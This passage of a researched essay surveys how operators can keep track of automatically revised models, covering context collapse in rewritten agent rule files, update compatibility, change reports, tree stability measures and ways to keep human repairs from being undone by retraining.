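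*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a language model rewrote such a file as a whole. Before the rewrite, the file contained 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The model cut the file to 122 tokens in one step, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no such file.

Compared with having no file, the long file had added three percentage points, and the short summary took away more than six. An operator could easily have welcomed the rewrite, because 122 tokens take less than a minute to read and 18,282 take about an hour. By any measure based on length, the file had become far more legible. This single case shows that one rewriting step can do this much damage, but not how often that happens.

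*Agentic Context Engineering* identifies two problems with rewriting: brevity bias, a tendency to drop specific knowledge in favour of short summaries, and context collapse, the gradual loss of detail through repeated rewriting. The proposed remedy, ACE, treats the file as a growing playbook. The agent attempts a task, a second step draws lessons from the attempt, and a third works those lessons into the playbook through small, structured updates. The researchers report that this prevents context collapse. It should also help the operator, because she can check a few changed entries instead of rereading everything, though the playbook may still grow longer than she has time to read.

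The length of a file is an unlikely explanation for a collapse in performance. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also reports a collapse, which it blames on repeatedly condensing experience into general lessons. It tested the effect of length on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI by padding the model's input with unrelated puzzles, from about 99,000 tokens up to about 791,000. The accuracy of the language model GPT-5.5 fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, and that of GPT-5.4 from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant, and both were far smaller than the collapse. Because accuracy fell for both models and there were only ten runs per condition, the test can't rule out that length does some harm. But it weakens the case for having a model shorten its own rules.

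*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, describes ACE and a more recent method called MCE as part of a move towards optimising the strategy for writing the text as well as the text itself. An operator who had learned how an agent usually amends its rules could then find that the way it does so had also changed.

Prose rules are also harder to compare than trees. The payment tree has three yes/no conditions, so a program can run two versions of it on all eight combinations and confirm that a reordering changed nothing. The possible inputs to a rule like "look for an email about a trip" can't be listed this way. If the agent changes it to "check the customer's recent messages", the meaning might stay the same, or the agent might start checking text messages that it used to ignore. The only way to find out is to replay stored cases with both versions of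 the file.

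## Keeping a person's mental model current

An operator may know the payment tree's structure, meaning which conditions it tests, in what order, and what each leaf decides. She may also know where it errs, for instance that most payments held at leaf 5 turn out to be holiday purchases, while the holds at leaf 1 are usually right. A new colleague could learn the structure from the screen in ten minutes. Learning where it errs takes weeks of finding out how cases ended, and people can do it without ever seeing the tree.

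A revision can make either kind of knowledge out of date and leave the other intact. After the tests are reordered, the operator can no longer find leaf 5, though she still knows which mistakes the tree makes. After the upstream change to "abroad", the tree makes mistakes she has never seen, even though she knows every line on the screen. Her knowledge of the mistakes can also go out of date without any revision, because thieves change their habits.

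### A better version and a worse result

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens when people's knowledge of a program's errors goes out of date. They hired online workers to sort box-like objects into defective and not defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't get better at the sorting itself and could only learn when to trust Marvin. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. A worker who didn't trust the advice could press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

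Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would break even (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To earn anything, the worker had to find the pattern in the errors, for example that Marvin was wrong about every blue square. Someone who knew this could press "compute" for blue squares, accept the rest, and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

Each worker handled 150 objects. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update was compatible with what the workers had learned, because Marvin was now wrong only about some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. For another group it was incompatible, because Marvin started to make mistakes on objects it had previously got right. The compatible update improved the joint performance of worker and program, but the incompatible one made it worse than it would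 have been with the old, less accurate Marvin.

Suppose, for example, that all the better program's new errors fall among objects on which the worker has learned to trust its advice. If she keeps to her old rule, she accepts right advice on 65% of the objects and wrong advice on 15%, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents per object. She can earn 3.4 cents per object once she has learned the new pattern of errors.

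The size of the effect depends on the penalty, which Bansal and colleagues set high to imitate decisions with serious consequences. The new pattern of errors was also harder to learn because it involved three features instead of two. The compatible group faced this harder pattern too, but its members could safely keep using the old rule. The experiment is good evidence that higher accuracy can temporarily come with worse results in a task where people rely on knowing the system's errors. An operator relies on this knowledge less directly, to decide which holds to investigate first and where a fault is likely to be.

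### Counting the new errors

Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases that both versions decide correctly) / (cases that the old version decided correctly).

The score equals 1 if the new version makes no new errors and 0 if it fails on every case the old version got right. Suppose the bank tests two versions of a tree on 1,000 payments whose correct labels it knows.

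| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, and compatibility is 850 / 900, or 94.4%. That score is weak reassurance, because two versions with these accuracies can't score below 92.2%, even if every error the new version makes is on a decision the old version got right. If their errors were independent, the expected score would be 93%. The table gives a better idea of what the operator faces. Of the 100 errors she knows about, 80 no longer happen, and of the 70 errors the new version makes, 50 are new to her.

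Some new errors matter more than others. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it makes no new errors on the cases where a particular person trusted the system. If 30 of the 50 newly wrong payments are of a kind the bank's reviewers already check by hand, the reviewers are likely to miss only the other 20. People differ in what they trust, and Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) report in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that training for compatibility with individual users improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average.

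Ordinary retraining does not prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 cases, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions. The least compatible update was to a simple linear model that predicted deaths in hospital. The new version was better at ranking patients by risk, but it got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right, giving it a compatibility score of 40%. A neural network for the same task improved more and scored 76%, which suggests that the size of an improvement is a poor guide to how many correct predictions will become wrong. These were large revisions, since 200 cases give a model little to learn from. A mature system retrained on slightly fresher data may change much less.

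Compatibility is also blind to structure. The reordered payment tree scores 100%, however long the operator needs to learn her way around it.

### Recognising an update that did harm

A person who can reject a revision needs to know whether it helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can tell, using 280 participants. Each participant watched a program collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected the moves they disagreed with. A second program then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. After each of five rounds, most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

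One group watched both policies on the board where they had made their corrections. Another watched them on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group learned only that the program had changed and had to accept the new version.

When an update had made the policy worse overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected were right only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though the researchers had warned everybody that updates could do harm. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. The demonstration may also have misled people. In the control group, updates improved performance on the corrected board 74% of the time but average performance across all 18 test boards only 65% of the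 time, so some updates must have improved performance on the corrected board and worsened it elsewhere.

Operators risk the same mistake if they test a repair by replaying the complaint that prompted it. The holiday payment now passes, so the repair seems to work, but the replay doesn't show how the repair affects anyone else's payments. People may even prefer this kind of test. Those who saw the corrected board rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the program, though overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three kinds of demonstration.

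Picking the most informative case is harder at a bank than on a grid, because Solomon and colleagues' program had the exact score of each policy on every board, while a bank may have to wait weeks for outcomes. One striking case can also mislead if a revision is slightly better almost everywhere but much worse in one place. The participants were not experts and could not read the policies, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fraud analyst would judge a change to a tree she can inspect.

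### Half the rules in a year

Maintainers had trouble keeping up with changing rules long before any program revised rules by itself. Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule-based system called XCON to configure the computers it sold. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it, mainly to make maintenance easier.

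If half of the 6,200 rules change each year, that is 3,100 rules, or about 12 every working day. A maintainer can manage 12 by reading them daily, but would have about 250 to read after a month's leave. Someone who had learned the whole system and then spent a year on another project would not know which half of their knowledge was still reliable.

The turnover was probably uneven. If maintainers kept changing the same few hundred rules, the rest would have stayed the same and people could have learned them once, but the yearly figure alone doesn't show whether this happened.

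### Two simple change reports

The obvious remedy is to tell people what has changed. The simplest report is a textual difference, like the ones programmers use for code, which lists the lines that differ between two versions. Another is a difference in decisions, which lists the cases that the two versions decide differently in a replay.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 stored payments, 60 of them between 400 and 500 euros, with 15 of those 60 for each combination of merchant and location. The table shows both reports for the three revisions of the payment tree described earlier.

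| Revision | Textual difference | Difference in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining reorders the tests | Nearly every line, with no sign that the decisions are the same | Empty, with no sign that leaf 5 has gone |
| The threshold falls from 500 to 400 euros | One digit, with no sign of how many payments it affects | 30 payments that went from "pass" to "hold", with no sign that a threshold is the cause |
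| "Abroad" gets a new meaning upstream | Empty | Empty if the replay reuses stored answers; otherwise a list of payments with no cause |

Each report leaves out something that the other includes, except in the last row, where both can be empty. As after an upstream repair, the replay needs fresh answers, which are awkward to get for some conditions. A merchant that was new in March is no longer new in June, so querying the database again in June would produce differences unrelated to any revision. The program has to check whether the merchant was new on the day of the payment, and not every database supports that query.

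A replay can also miss rare cases. If one payment in 1,000 is of a certain kind, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none. For trees, a program can avoid this by comparing the structures directly. It pairs each leaf of the old tree with each leaf of the new one and checks whether any payment could reach both. If one could, and the two leaves give different decisions, their combined conditions describe a group of payments whose decision has changed.

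For the new threshold, there are 36 pairs of leaves to check, and in two of them the old and new leaves give different decisions. Old leaf 4 and new leaf 1 share payments of 400 to 500 euros made at home to new merchants. Old leaf 6 and new leaf 2 share payments of the same size made abroad to known merchants. Both groups go from "pass" to "hold". This comparison is exact, gives the range of amounts, and covers payments that nobody has made yet. It cannot reveal upstream changes, because it compares only the conditions as written. Two trees with 250 leaves each have 62,500 pairs to check. A computer can do that quickly, but the resulting list may be far too long for anyone to read.

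### Learning a model of the difference

If the exact list is too long, or if the models are forests that nobody can read, a program can learn a short approximation of the difference. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeltaXplainer, which does this for any two binary classifiers. It pools the training cases of both versions and runs both versions on every case. It labels each case 1 if the versions disagree and 0 if they agree, then learns a decision tree that predicts this label. Every path that ends in 1 becomes a rule, with repeated tests on the same feature merged into one range. The user sets one number, the smallest share of cases that a leaf may contain. A higher setting gives fewer, broader rules.

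Rida and colleagues illustrate this with artificial loan applications. They trained one forest, shifted the ages, salaries and education levels in later data, and trained a second forest on all the data. DeltaXplainer used four rules to describe where the two forests disagreed. Together the rules covered about 6% of the applications. All four apply only to salaries above 170,824.88, and one concerns applicants older than 129.62. That impossible age would make a careful reader suspect the data, and the shift had in fact pushed the values beyond their normal range.

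The rules show where the versions disagree but not in which direction. For the payment tree, a perfect DeltaXplainer report would list the same two groups as the comparison of leaves, but it would not show whether the new version holds or passes those payments. The operator would have to run an example to find out.

How well the rules work depends on the kind of change. The next table gives averages over ten runs on electricity-market data, with each leaf containing at least 1% of the cases. Precision is the share of covered cases that really changed, and recall is the share of changed cases that the rules cover.

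| Change in the later data | Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abrupt shift in some features | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled feature values | 30.3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Slight random noise | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

An operator gets seven or eight rules that cover most of the change after an abrupt shift, but only two after a slight one. Those two rules miss three quarters of the changed decisions, and about half of the cases they cover haven't changed. The method's accuracy after the slight shift was still 95%, because few decisions had changed. Allowing smaller leaves raised recall only to about 0.4 and produced up to 62 rules. With large leaves the program often found no rule, and an operator could easily mistake an empty report for an unchanged system. Rida and colleagues did not test the rules on readers and list this as future work.

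A joint surrogate tree, which imitates both versions at once, keeps more of the context. The two imitations share their tests and divide only where the versions need different ones. For the lower threshold, a joint tree could test the merchant first and then the location. If the merchant is new and the card is abroad, both versions hold the payment, and if neither is true, both pass it. On the other two branches the tree divides, and the old version checks whether the amount is over 500 euros while the new one checks whether it is over 400. The operator can see what changed, in which direction, and what stayed the same.

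Like any surrogate, such a tree can misrepresent the models it imitates, and two imitations leave more room for error than one. An earlier method, which Rida and colleagues attribute to Nair and others, builds a separate set of rules for each version and compares the two sets, so a difference between them may come from the imitation rather than the models. Sharing the tree's upper tests reduces this risk but can't remove it.

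### Differences in words

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) uses language models to describe in prose how two classifiers differ. A language model receives a sample of cases with both classifiers' outputs and describes where they agree and disagree, including the relevant ranges of values. To test a description, a second language model reads it along with new cases and one classifier's outputs, then predicts the other classifier's outputs.

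One test used pairs of decision trees that predict whether people will donate blood. The trees in each pair had similar accuracy but disagreed on 20% to 25% of the cases. With the best of four language models, all from 2024, the second model was right on 83% of the cases where the trees agreed and 70% of those where they disagreed, or about 80% overall. A reader with no description could do nearly as well by assuming that the trees always agree, which would be right for 75% to 80% of the cases. The description helps on the cases where the trees disagree, all of which that reader would get wrong.

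The descriptions improved when the language model also received the text of both trees. The figures rose to 94% and 75%, or about 90% overall, which is clearly better than assuming agreement. Giving the language model a neural network's weights helped much less. Readable structures have the practical advantage that a program reporting on them can read them too.

A quarter of the disagreements still came out wrong, and each comparison involved fewer than 20 of them. The trees also differed far more than two successive versions of a payment tree normally would. If a revision changes 5 decisions in 1,000, a sample small enough to fit into a prompt might contain none of them. The evaluation included no people, so it isn't clear whether they would understand the descriptions as well as the second language model did. A fluent paragraph with one wrong threshold may do more damage than a table, which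 at least shows the numbers it came from.

### Telling people only what they need

All these reports describe the difference between two versions of the system. The operator needs to know how the system differs from what she believes about it, and that difference may be smaller. Model reconciliation, an idea from research on AI planning, starts from this second difference. A planning program works out a series of actions towards a goal, and its plan may baffle an observer who has a different picture of the program's abilities or goals. In model reconciliation, the explanation corrects the observer's picture until the behaviour makes sense. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) surveys this work.

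For a decision tree, let M be the real system, H the operator's picture of it, and v the case she is asking about. The program looks for the smallest set of corrections E such that

the decision for v according to H, corrected by E, is the decision that M makes.

Suppose the updaters have reordered the tests, lowered the threshold to 400 euros and redefined "abroad", while the operator still has the old tree in mind. She asks why the system held a 450-euro payment made at home to a new merchant based in the same country. The program gives the smallest correction, which is that the threshold is now 400 euros. It leaves out the reordering and the new meaning of "abroad" because neither affects the decision on this payment. A text diff would have shown her every changed line.

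This saving leaves her unaware of the other two changes. If she tries to edit leaf 5, she will look for it in a tree that no longer contains it. The program could instead correct H until it gives the right decision for every possible payment. That would cover the redefinition but not the reordering, which changes no decisions. An operator who edits the structure therefore needs a third standard, which requires her picture of the relevant branch to match the branch itself.

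An explanation helps only if the program's record of H is accurate. Suppose a report last week announced the new meaning of "abroad", and the program recorded it as read, but the person was on leave and didn't see it. A customer at home then pays 450 euros to a familiar shop registered in Ireland, and the system holds the payment because the amount is over 400 euros and the shop counts as abroad. The program explains only the new threshold, because its record shows that she already knows the new meaning of "abroad". Using the new threshold and the old meaning, she works out that the payment should pass. The explanation is true, and it is as short as possible for someone who had read the report, but it doesn't help her understand why the payment was held.

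Zahedi and colleagues point out a similar assumption in related systems that try to correct a person's view of the task itself. All the examples they discuss assume that the system's estimate of the person's view is correct.

Some evidence suggests that such estimates are hard to get right. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and to estimate after each set how many another person or an AI system had got right. Without feedback, people expected an AI system to beat their own score by 3 questions on average, and another person by 0.8. With feedback, their estimates adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end they still rated accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than people of about the same accuracy. A program that assumed people had learned the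 true score from 16 rounds of feedback would have been slightly but systematically wrong.

That study measured only a general impression of ability. A person's mental picture of a tree contains many separate beliefs, which may be wrong even if she has seen the tree. The readers in the CoExplain experiment often mispredicted house-price decisions with the tree in front of them. The program could estimate H better by showing the operator two payments that the old and new versions decide differently, one for each group in the comparison of leaves, and asking her to predict the outcomes. A wrong answer would show which correction she needs. This takes a minute, and nobody has to assume that she read last week's report.

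### When revisions outpace review

Even short reports take time to read. If the bank retrains its tree 20 times a day and the operator needs three minutes to read each report, she spends an hour a day on them. If she has only half an hour, ten reports go unread each day, or 50 in a five-day week.

She can skip most of the backlog if the report compares the current tree with the last version she read, because many of the changes in between will have cancelled out. The bank still has to store the intermediate versions, since it needs Wednesday's tree to investigate a complaint about Wednesday's payment. Comparing with the last version she read also catches small changes that add up. Suppose the program instead compares each tree with the previous night's and reports a revision only if it changes at least ten decisions in the stored sample. An updater that changes a different five decisions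 every night will never trigger a report, and after a month 150 decisions will have changed without her knowing.

People have no such shortcut for learning where the system errs, because they learn that from outcomes. Kelly and colleagues' participants needed 48 to 72 questions before their estimates settled, and they saw the true score after each set. Marvin's users had 75 objects, with an immediate result for each, before the update. At the bank, proof that a payment was fraudulent may take three weeks to arrive. By then, at 20 versions a day, the tree that let the payment through is 420 versions old, and what the operator learns from its mistake may no longer apply to the current tree.

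The experiments have tested only part of the argument based on these calculations. They show that one incompatible update can make a team perform worse, and that people often fail to recognise a harmful update unless somebody picks a revealing example. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' study went through at most one update and participants in Solomon and colleagues' study went through five, but neither study varied how often the system changed. How quickly an operator loses track of a tree is therefore unknown, though it surely depends on the size of the tree, the kind of revision and the quality of the reports.

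XCON is the closest example from real use. It kept performing satisfactorily while half its rules changed every year, which suggests that high turnover need not end in failure. But maintaining it became harder, and Digital decided to rewrite the system. XCON's maintainers also had an advantage that the bank's operator lacks. People wrote the changes, so at least one person had known what each changed rule was for.

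## Limiting revisions and protecting human repairs

Change reports help an operator keep up with revisions, but they don't reduce the number of revisions. A bank can also make its updaters change the tree less and stop them from undoing repairs. Both measures have drawbacks, which are greatest when fraud itself has changed.

### Trees learned from nearly the same data

A decision tree can change a lot when it is retrained, even if nothing in the world has changed. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, trained 50 models with each method on each of ten public datasets, leaving out a tenth of the cases each time. Any two models therefore shared about nine tenths of their training cases. Decision trees were among the least consistent in the features they used. Linear models were the most consistent but also the least accurate, so a bank that switched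 to them for stability would probably make more errors.

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) give an example of such a change in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*. They learned a tree from half of their training records of patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, then learned it again from all of them. The first tree was four tests deep and used five features, while the second was two tests deep and used two features. A doctor who had learned the first tree would have had to start again, although the only change was the added records.

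The greedy search explains much of this. If "merchant new" scores only slightly higher than "card abroad" at the top of the tree, a few extra payments can reverse their order. The program then splits the payments into different groups and learns the rest of the tree from them. Structural stability is how well a structure keeps its form when a program relearns it from changed data.

### Stable form and stable decisions

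A decision tree's predictions can change even when its tests stay the same. For example, a leaf labeled "hold" because 21 of its 40 past payments were fraudulent would switch to "pass" if retraining changed the count to 19 of 40. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates two sources of unstable predictions: chance variation in the estimates inside the leaves and instability in the tests that define the leaves.

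Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, separately measured the form and predictions of trees that recommend software settings. For each of 127 datasets, they learned 20 trees, changing only the random choices and the random half of the data. They counted the trees as agreeing on a test case if their predictions varied little compared with the data as a whole. With default settings, the trees agreed on 2.9% of the cases. Better settings raised this to 13.7% and also improved the recommendations, but the trees still differed as much as before in the features they tested.

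Rayegan and colleagues conclude that unstable form does not need fixing. Variety is largely unavoidable because many different trees fit the same data almost equally well, and users depend on the recommendations rather than the form. That is reasonable for people who only follow recommendations, but an operator who has to edit leaf 5 relies on the form to find it. The trees in this study are also an extreme case, because they were trained on only 20 to 50 labelled examples.

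Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, give more weight to a model's structure. They argue that predictions follow from structure, and that controlling structure is more demanding than controlling predictions. One of their remedies is to keep the learning algorithm's settings fixed between updates instead of choosing them again each time. Strategies of this kind made boosted trees and additive models much more stable with a negligible effect on performance, though the study did not cover single trees.

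### Measuring how far apart two trees are

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and updates of nodes that turns one tree into another. Lowering the payment tree's threshold from 500 euros to 400 takes one update, so the distance is 1. Adding an exception for travellers at leaf 5 takes two insertions: a node that tests whether the customer announced a trip, and a "pass" leaf below it. The old "hold" leaf becomes the node's other branch.

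The tree that nightly retraining reordered has the same shape as the old one and makes the same decisions, but four of its five internal nodes contain a different test, so the edit distance between the two trees is 4. Bertsimas and Digalakis object to edit distance because it treats logically equivalent trees as different.

Their own measure ignores the order of the tests along a path. It describes each path by the values it accepts and the decision it reaches. The distance between path 1 and path 2 is

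d = Σ ( |u₁ − u₂| + |l₁ − l₂| ) / 2r + Σ m / c + λk.

The first sum covers numerical features, where u and l are the highest and lowest values that a path accepts and r is the feature's full range. The second sum covers categorical features, where m is the number of categories that only one of the two paths accepts and c is the total number of categories. In the last term, k is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 otherwise, so the term adds λ only when they differ.

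A program pairs the paths of the two trees to minimize the total distance. If one tree has more paths, each unpaired path adds a penalty that depends on how much of the features' ranges it covers. Dividing the total by an upper limit for trees of that depth gives a percentage. The table shows both measures for the three revisions of the payment tree, with amounts from 0 to 1,000 euros and λ set to 6.

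| Revision | Edit distance | Path distance | Changed decisions in the 1,000 stored payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the tests | 4 | 1.6% | 0 |
| Moving the threshold from 500 to 400 euros | 1 | 0.3% | 30 |
| Redefining "abroad" upstream | 0 | 0% | Depends on the payments |

The objection to edit distance also applies, in part, to path distance. Path distance is zero only if two trees have exactly the same paths, so it is above zero for the reordered tree, which reaches the same decisions by different paths. Both measures better indicate how much an operator must reread than how many customers a revision affects.

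A small percentage distance can also reflect a large change to a tree. When Bertsimas and Digalakis changed trees' thresholds by 50% on average, the expected distance was 12.5%. The two sarcoma trees were nearly as far apart, at 11.21%.

### Choosing the closest of several good trees

Many trees fit the data almost equally well, which is why form varies so much, but it also gives the bank a choice. A program can train many candidates and pick the tree f that

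minimises d(f_old, f) subject to loss(f) ≤ (1 + α) × loss of the best candidate.

The tolerance α is the extra error that the bank will accept, as a share of the best candidate's error. If the best candidate makes 60 errors in 1,000 payments and α is 0.05, any tree with up to 63 errors qualifies, and the program picks the one most like the tree in use.

Bertsimas and Digalakis use a variant that compares each candidate with many trees learned from the earlier data, not just the one in use. With this variant, the retrained tree in the sarcoma example tested the same features as its predecessor, and only one threshold moved, by about 7% of its range, giving a distance of 0.18%.

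Across six health-care datasets, the most stable of the good candidate trees had an average distance 38% smaller than that of the most accurate. Its AUC was 4.6% lower, at 0.763 instead of 0.80. (AUC is the chance that a tree ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing.) The stable tree was also smaller, averaging 43.5 nodes instead of 55.9. However, few banks or hospitals would otherwise use the most accurate of hundreds of candidates. Compared with a tree chosen by ordinary cross-validation, the stable tree had a higher average AUC on three of the six datasets, so choosing a stable tree may lower AUC little or not at all in practice.

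Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, extend the idea to a series of updates. Their program picks one model for each of n successive batches of data so as to

minimise d(f₁, f₂) + d(f₂, f₃) + … + d(fₙ₋₁, fₙ),

with every model inside the tolerance for its own batch. On hospital records with no obvious shift over time, a tolerance of 0.05 reduced the total distance between successive CART trees by 29.7% and worsened predictions by 0.2%.

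When new data arrive, the program recalculates the whole series and deploys the last model in it. The new series may not include the tree that the operator read last month, so the new tree is not guaranteed to resemble it. In a test with boosted trees, the first of ten updates was larger than with ordinary retraining, eight were smaller, and one was the same size.

### Penalising changed predictions

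Blørstad, Lunde and Blaser (2024), in *Stable Update of Regression Trees*, limit changes in predictions instead of form. Their method is for trees that predict numbers. The new tree f₁ minimises the sum, over all cases, of

(y − f₁(x))² + γ (f₀(x) − f₁(x))²,

where y is the true value, f₀ is the old tree and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect is to pull each leaf towards the old prediction. If payments at a leaf now cost the bank 30 euros each on average and the old tree predicted 10, a γ of 0.5 gives a prediction of (30 + 0.5 × 10) / 1.5, or 23.3 euros. A γ of 2 gives 16.7. The penalty can be equal for all cases or stronger where the old tree's predictions were more certain.

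Blørstad and colleagues tested 120 penalty settings on six datasets. Every setting gave steadier predictions than ordinary retraining, and many also gave more accurate ones, especially when the penalty took the old tree's uncertainty into account. After five updates on housing data, four of five selected settings still predicted better than ordinary retraining. The fifth, which combined a strong penalty based on uncertainty with a strong one that ignored it, predicted worse. They did not measure whether the trees kept the same structure.

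### Penalising only new errors

A penalty on every changed prediction also discourages the program from correcting old mistakes. Training for compatibility, the share of the old version's correct decisions that the new version keeps, applies the penalty more narrowly. The program minimises

Σ loss(y, f₁(x)) + λ Σ loss(y, f₁(x)),

where the first sum covers all cases and the second only those that the old version decided correctly. (This λ is separate from the one in the path distance.)

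Imagine that the bank's old tree was right on 900 of 1,000 payments and that there are two candidates to replace it.

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 70 | 80 |
| New errors | 50 | 20 |
| Old errors corrected | 80 | 40 |
| Compatibility | 94.4% | 97.8% |

If each error counts as 1, tree A scores 70 + 50λ and tree B scores 80 + 20λ, so the program selects B once λ exceeds one third. By choosing B, the bank loses one percentage point of accuracy and gains 3.3 points of compatibility. A penalty on every changed decision would count 130 changes against tree A, even though 80 of them are corrections.

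The exchange rate depends on the data, and it can improve if the bank tailors the training to individual users, as Martinez and colleagues did.

### How retraining undoes a repair

All of these methods measure errors against stored labels, which may contain the same fault that somebody repaired. Suppose that until April the bank recorded a payment as fraud if the customer didn't answer a phone call within a day, and people on holiday often didn't answer in time. Of the 120 stored payments at leaf 5, 80 are labelled as fraud, though most of those were holiday purchases. In May, the operator changes the leaf from "hold" to "pass".

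Over the next month, 30 more payments reach the leaf, and two are fraudulent. The bank then retrains the tree on all its stored payments. The leaf now has 82 of 150 payments labelled as fraud, and it goes back to "hold" because the program learns from the labels and the operator changed only the tree. Nearly 50 new payments in total would have to reach the leaf before retraining gave "pass".

Compatibility training can prevent this, but only if the program compares the new tree with the edited one. The edited leaf is right on the 68 payments labelled as genuine. Going back to "hold" would turn all 68 into new errors, with a penalty of 68 × (1 + λ), while the penalty for keeping "pass" is 82. With a λ of 0.25, the penalties are 85 and 82, so the program keeps the repair. If the program instead compares the new tree with the last one it learned by itself, the extra weight falls on the 82 payments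 labelled as fraud and helps bring the fault back.

### Four ways to keep a repair

CoExplain, the editing system described earlier, lets users lock a threshold or a whole rule before asking for suggestions. A lock stops training from changing the constants that represent the threshold in the system's neural network. Chen and colleagues warn that freezing whole rules may be too restrictive and lower accuracy. A lock also protects only the node itself, so if retraining changes the tests above a locked leaf, different payments will reach it.

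Their softer alternative uses the formula that guides all of CoExplain's suggestions:

L = L_data + λ_b × L_behaviour + λ_t × L_topology.

The first term measures errors on the training data. The second measures how far the suggested tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree, and the third reflects the edit distance between the two trees. Users set the two weights with sliders. The program protects a rule without freezing it by counting changes to that rule more heavily in the edit distance. If a change to leaf 5 counts as five ordinary edits, training will change the leaf only if this improves the other terms by a correspondingly large amount.

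The bank could make the correction in the training data by relabelling the holiday purchases. Relabelling eight of the 82 would be enough to change leaf 5 back to "pass". If the labels are wrong, this removes the cause of the fault. The correction also still works if retraining produces a tree with no leaf 5. But relabelled cases influence every test the program considers, so they may change other branches. And if an operator invents labels to express a policy, the bank's data no longer records what happened.

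A fixed rule above the tree gives the firmest protection. The system first checks whether the payment is for 500 euros or less, to a new merchant, with the card abroad. If so, it passes the payment without consulting the tree, so retraining the tree cannot change the outcome. However, the tree on the screen may still read "hold" for these payments and mislead anyone who overlooks the rule. The rule also has its own copy of the threshold, so if an updater lowers the tree's threshold to 400 euros, the rule will still pass payments of up to 500.

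### When the repair becomes wrong

In September, thieves discover that small payments to new shops abroad go through. Of the 30 payments that reach leaf 5 each month, 20 are now fraudulent. The repair is now wrong, but every remedy that protected it still keeps it in place.

| Remedy | What happens after September |
|---|---|
| Locked leaf | It passes the frauds until somebody unlocks it, and retraining may add odd tests elsewhere to compensate |
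| Heavier penalty for changing the leaf | "Pass" survives until the evidence outweighs the extra penalty |
| Corrected training data | Genuine payments from earlier months outnumber the frauds for a while |
| Fixed rule above the tree | It passes the frauds even if the tree below has learned to hold them |

The delay can be long. If the bank has corrected all the old labels, leaf 5 has 240 stored payments by the end of August, 16 of them fraudulent, and frauds will not form a majority for another 21 months. If the program learns only from the latest 100 payments at the leaf, frauds will form a majority in two to three months. Using only recent payments does little harm to a good repair, because new payments keep confirming it.

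A lock or a fixed rule stays in force until someone changes it. The bank could train an unrestricted tree alongside the protected one, without using it for decisions, and list the payments on which the two trees disagree. In May the disagreements would have come from the unrestricted tree relearning the old labelling fault, and in the autumn they would come from the new fraud. The program can't distinguish these causes, so a person has to look at the cases.

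### The price of slower adaptation

The strongest reason not to limit an updater's revisions is that fraud changes, and a tree that changes slowly will miss new kinds of fraud. Constant retraining from scratch is very hard on an operator, but in Gower-Winter and Krempl's tests it ranked above all the online trees.

Bertsimas and colleagues' results also suggest that stability reduces performance more when the data shift. The tolerance that lowered the performance of CART trees by 0.2% on the hospital records lowered it by 1.57% on school yearbook photographs from 1930 to 2013 and by 2.98% on news headlines from 2012 to 2018. The comparison is rough, because the datasets differ in much more than drift. The trees for photographs and headlines also split on numbers produced by a neural network, so people could not have read them.

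The experiments more favourable to limiting revisions largely don't test what happens when the data change over time. Bertsimas and Digalakis split their data at random, as did Blørstad and colleagues, so the "later" cases came from the same mix as the earlier ones. Their results show that limiting revisions does little harm to performance when that mix stays the same.

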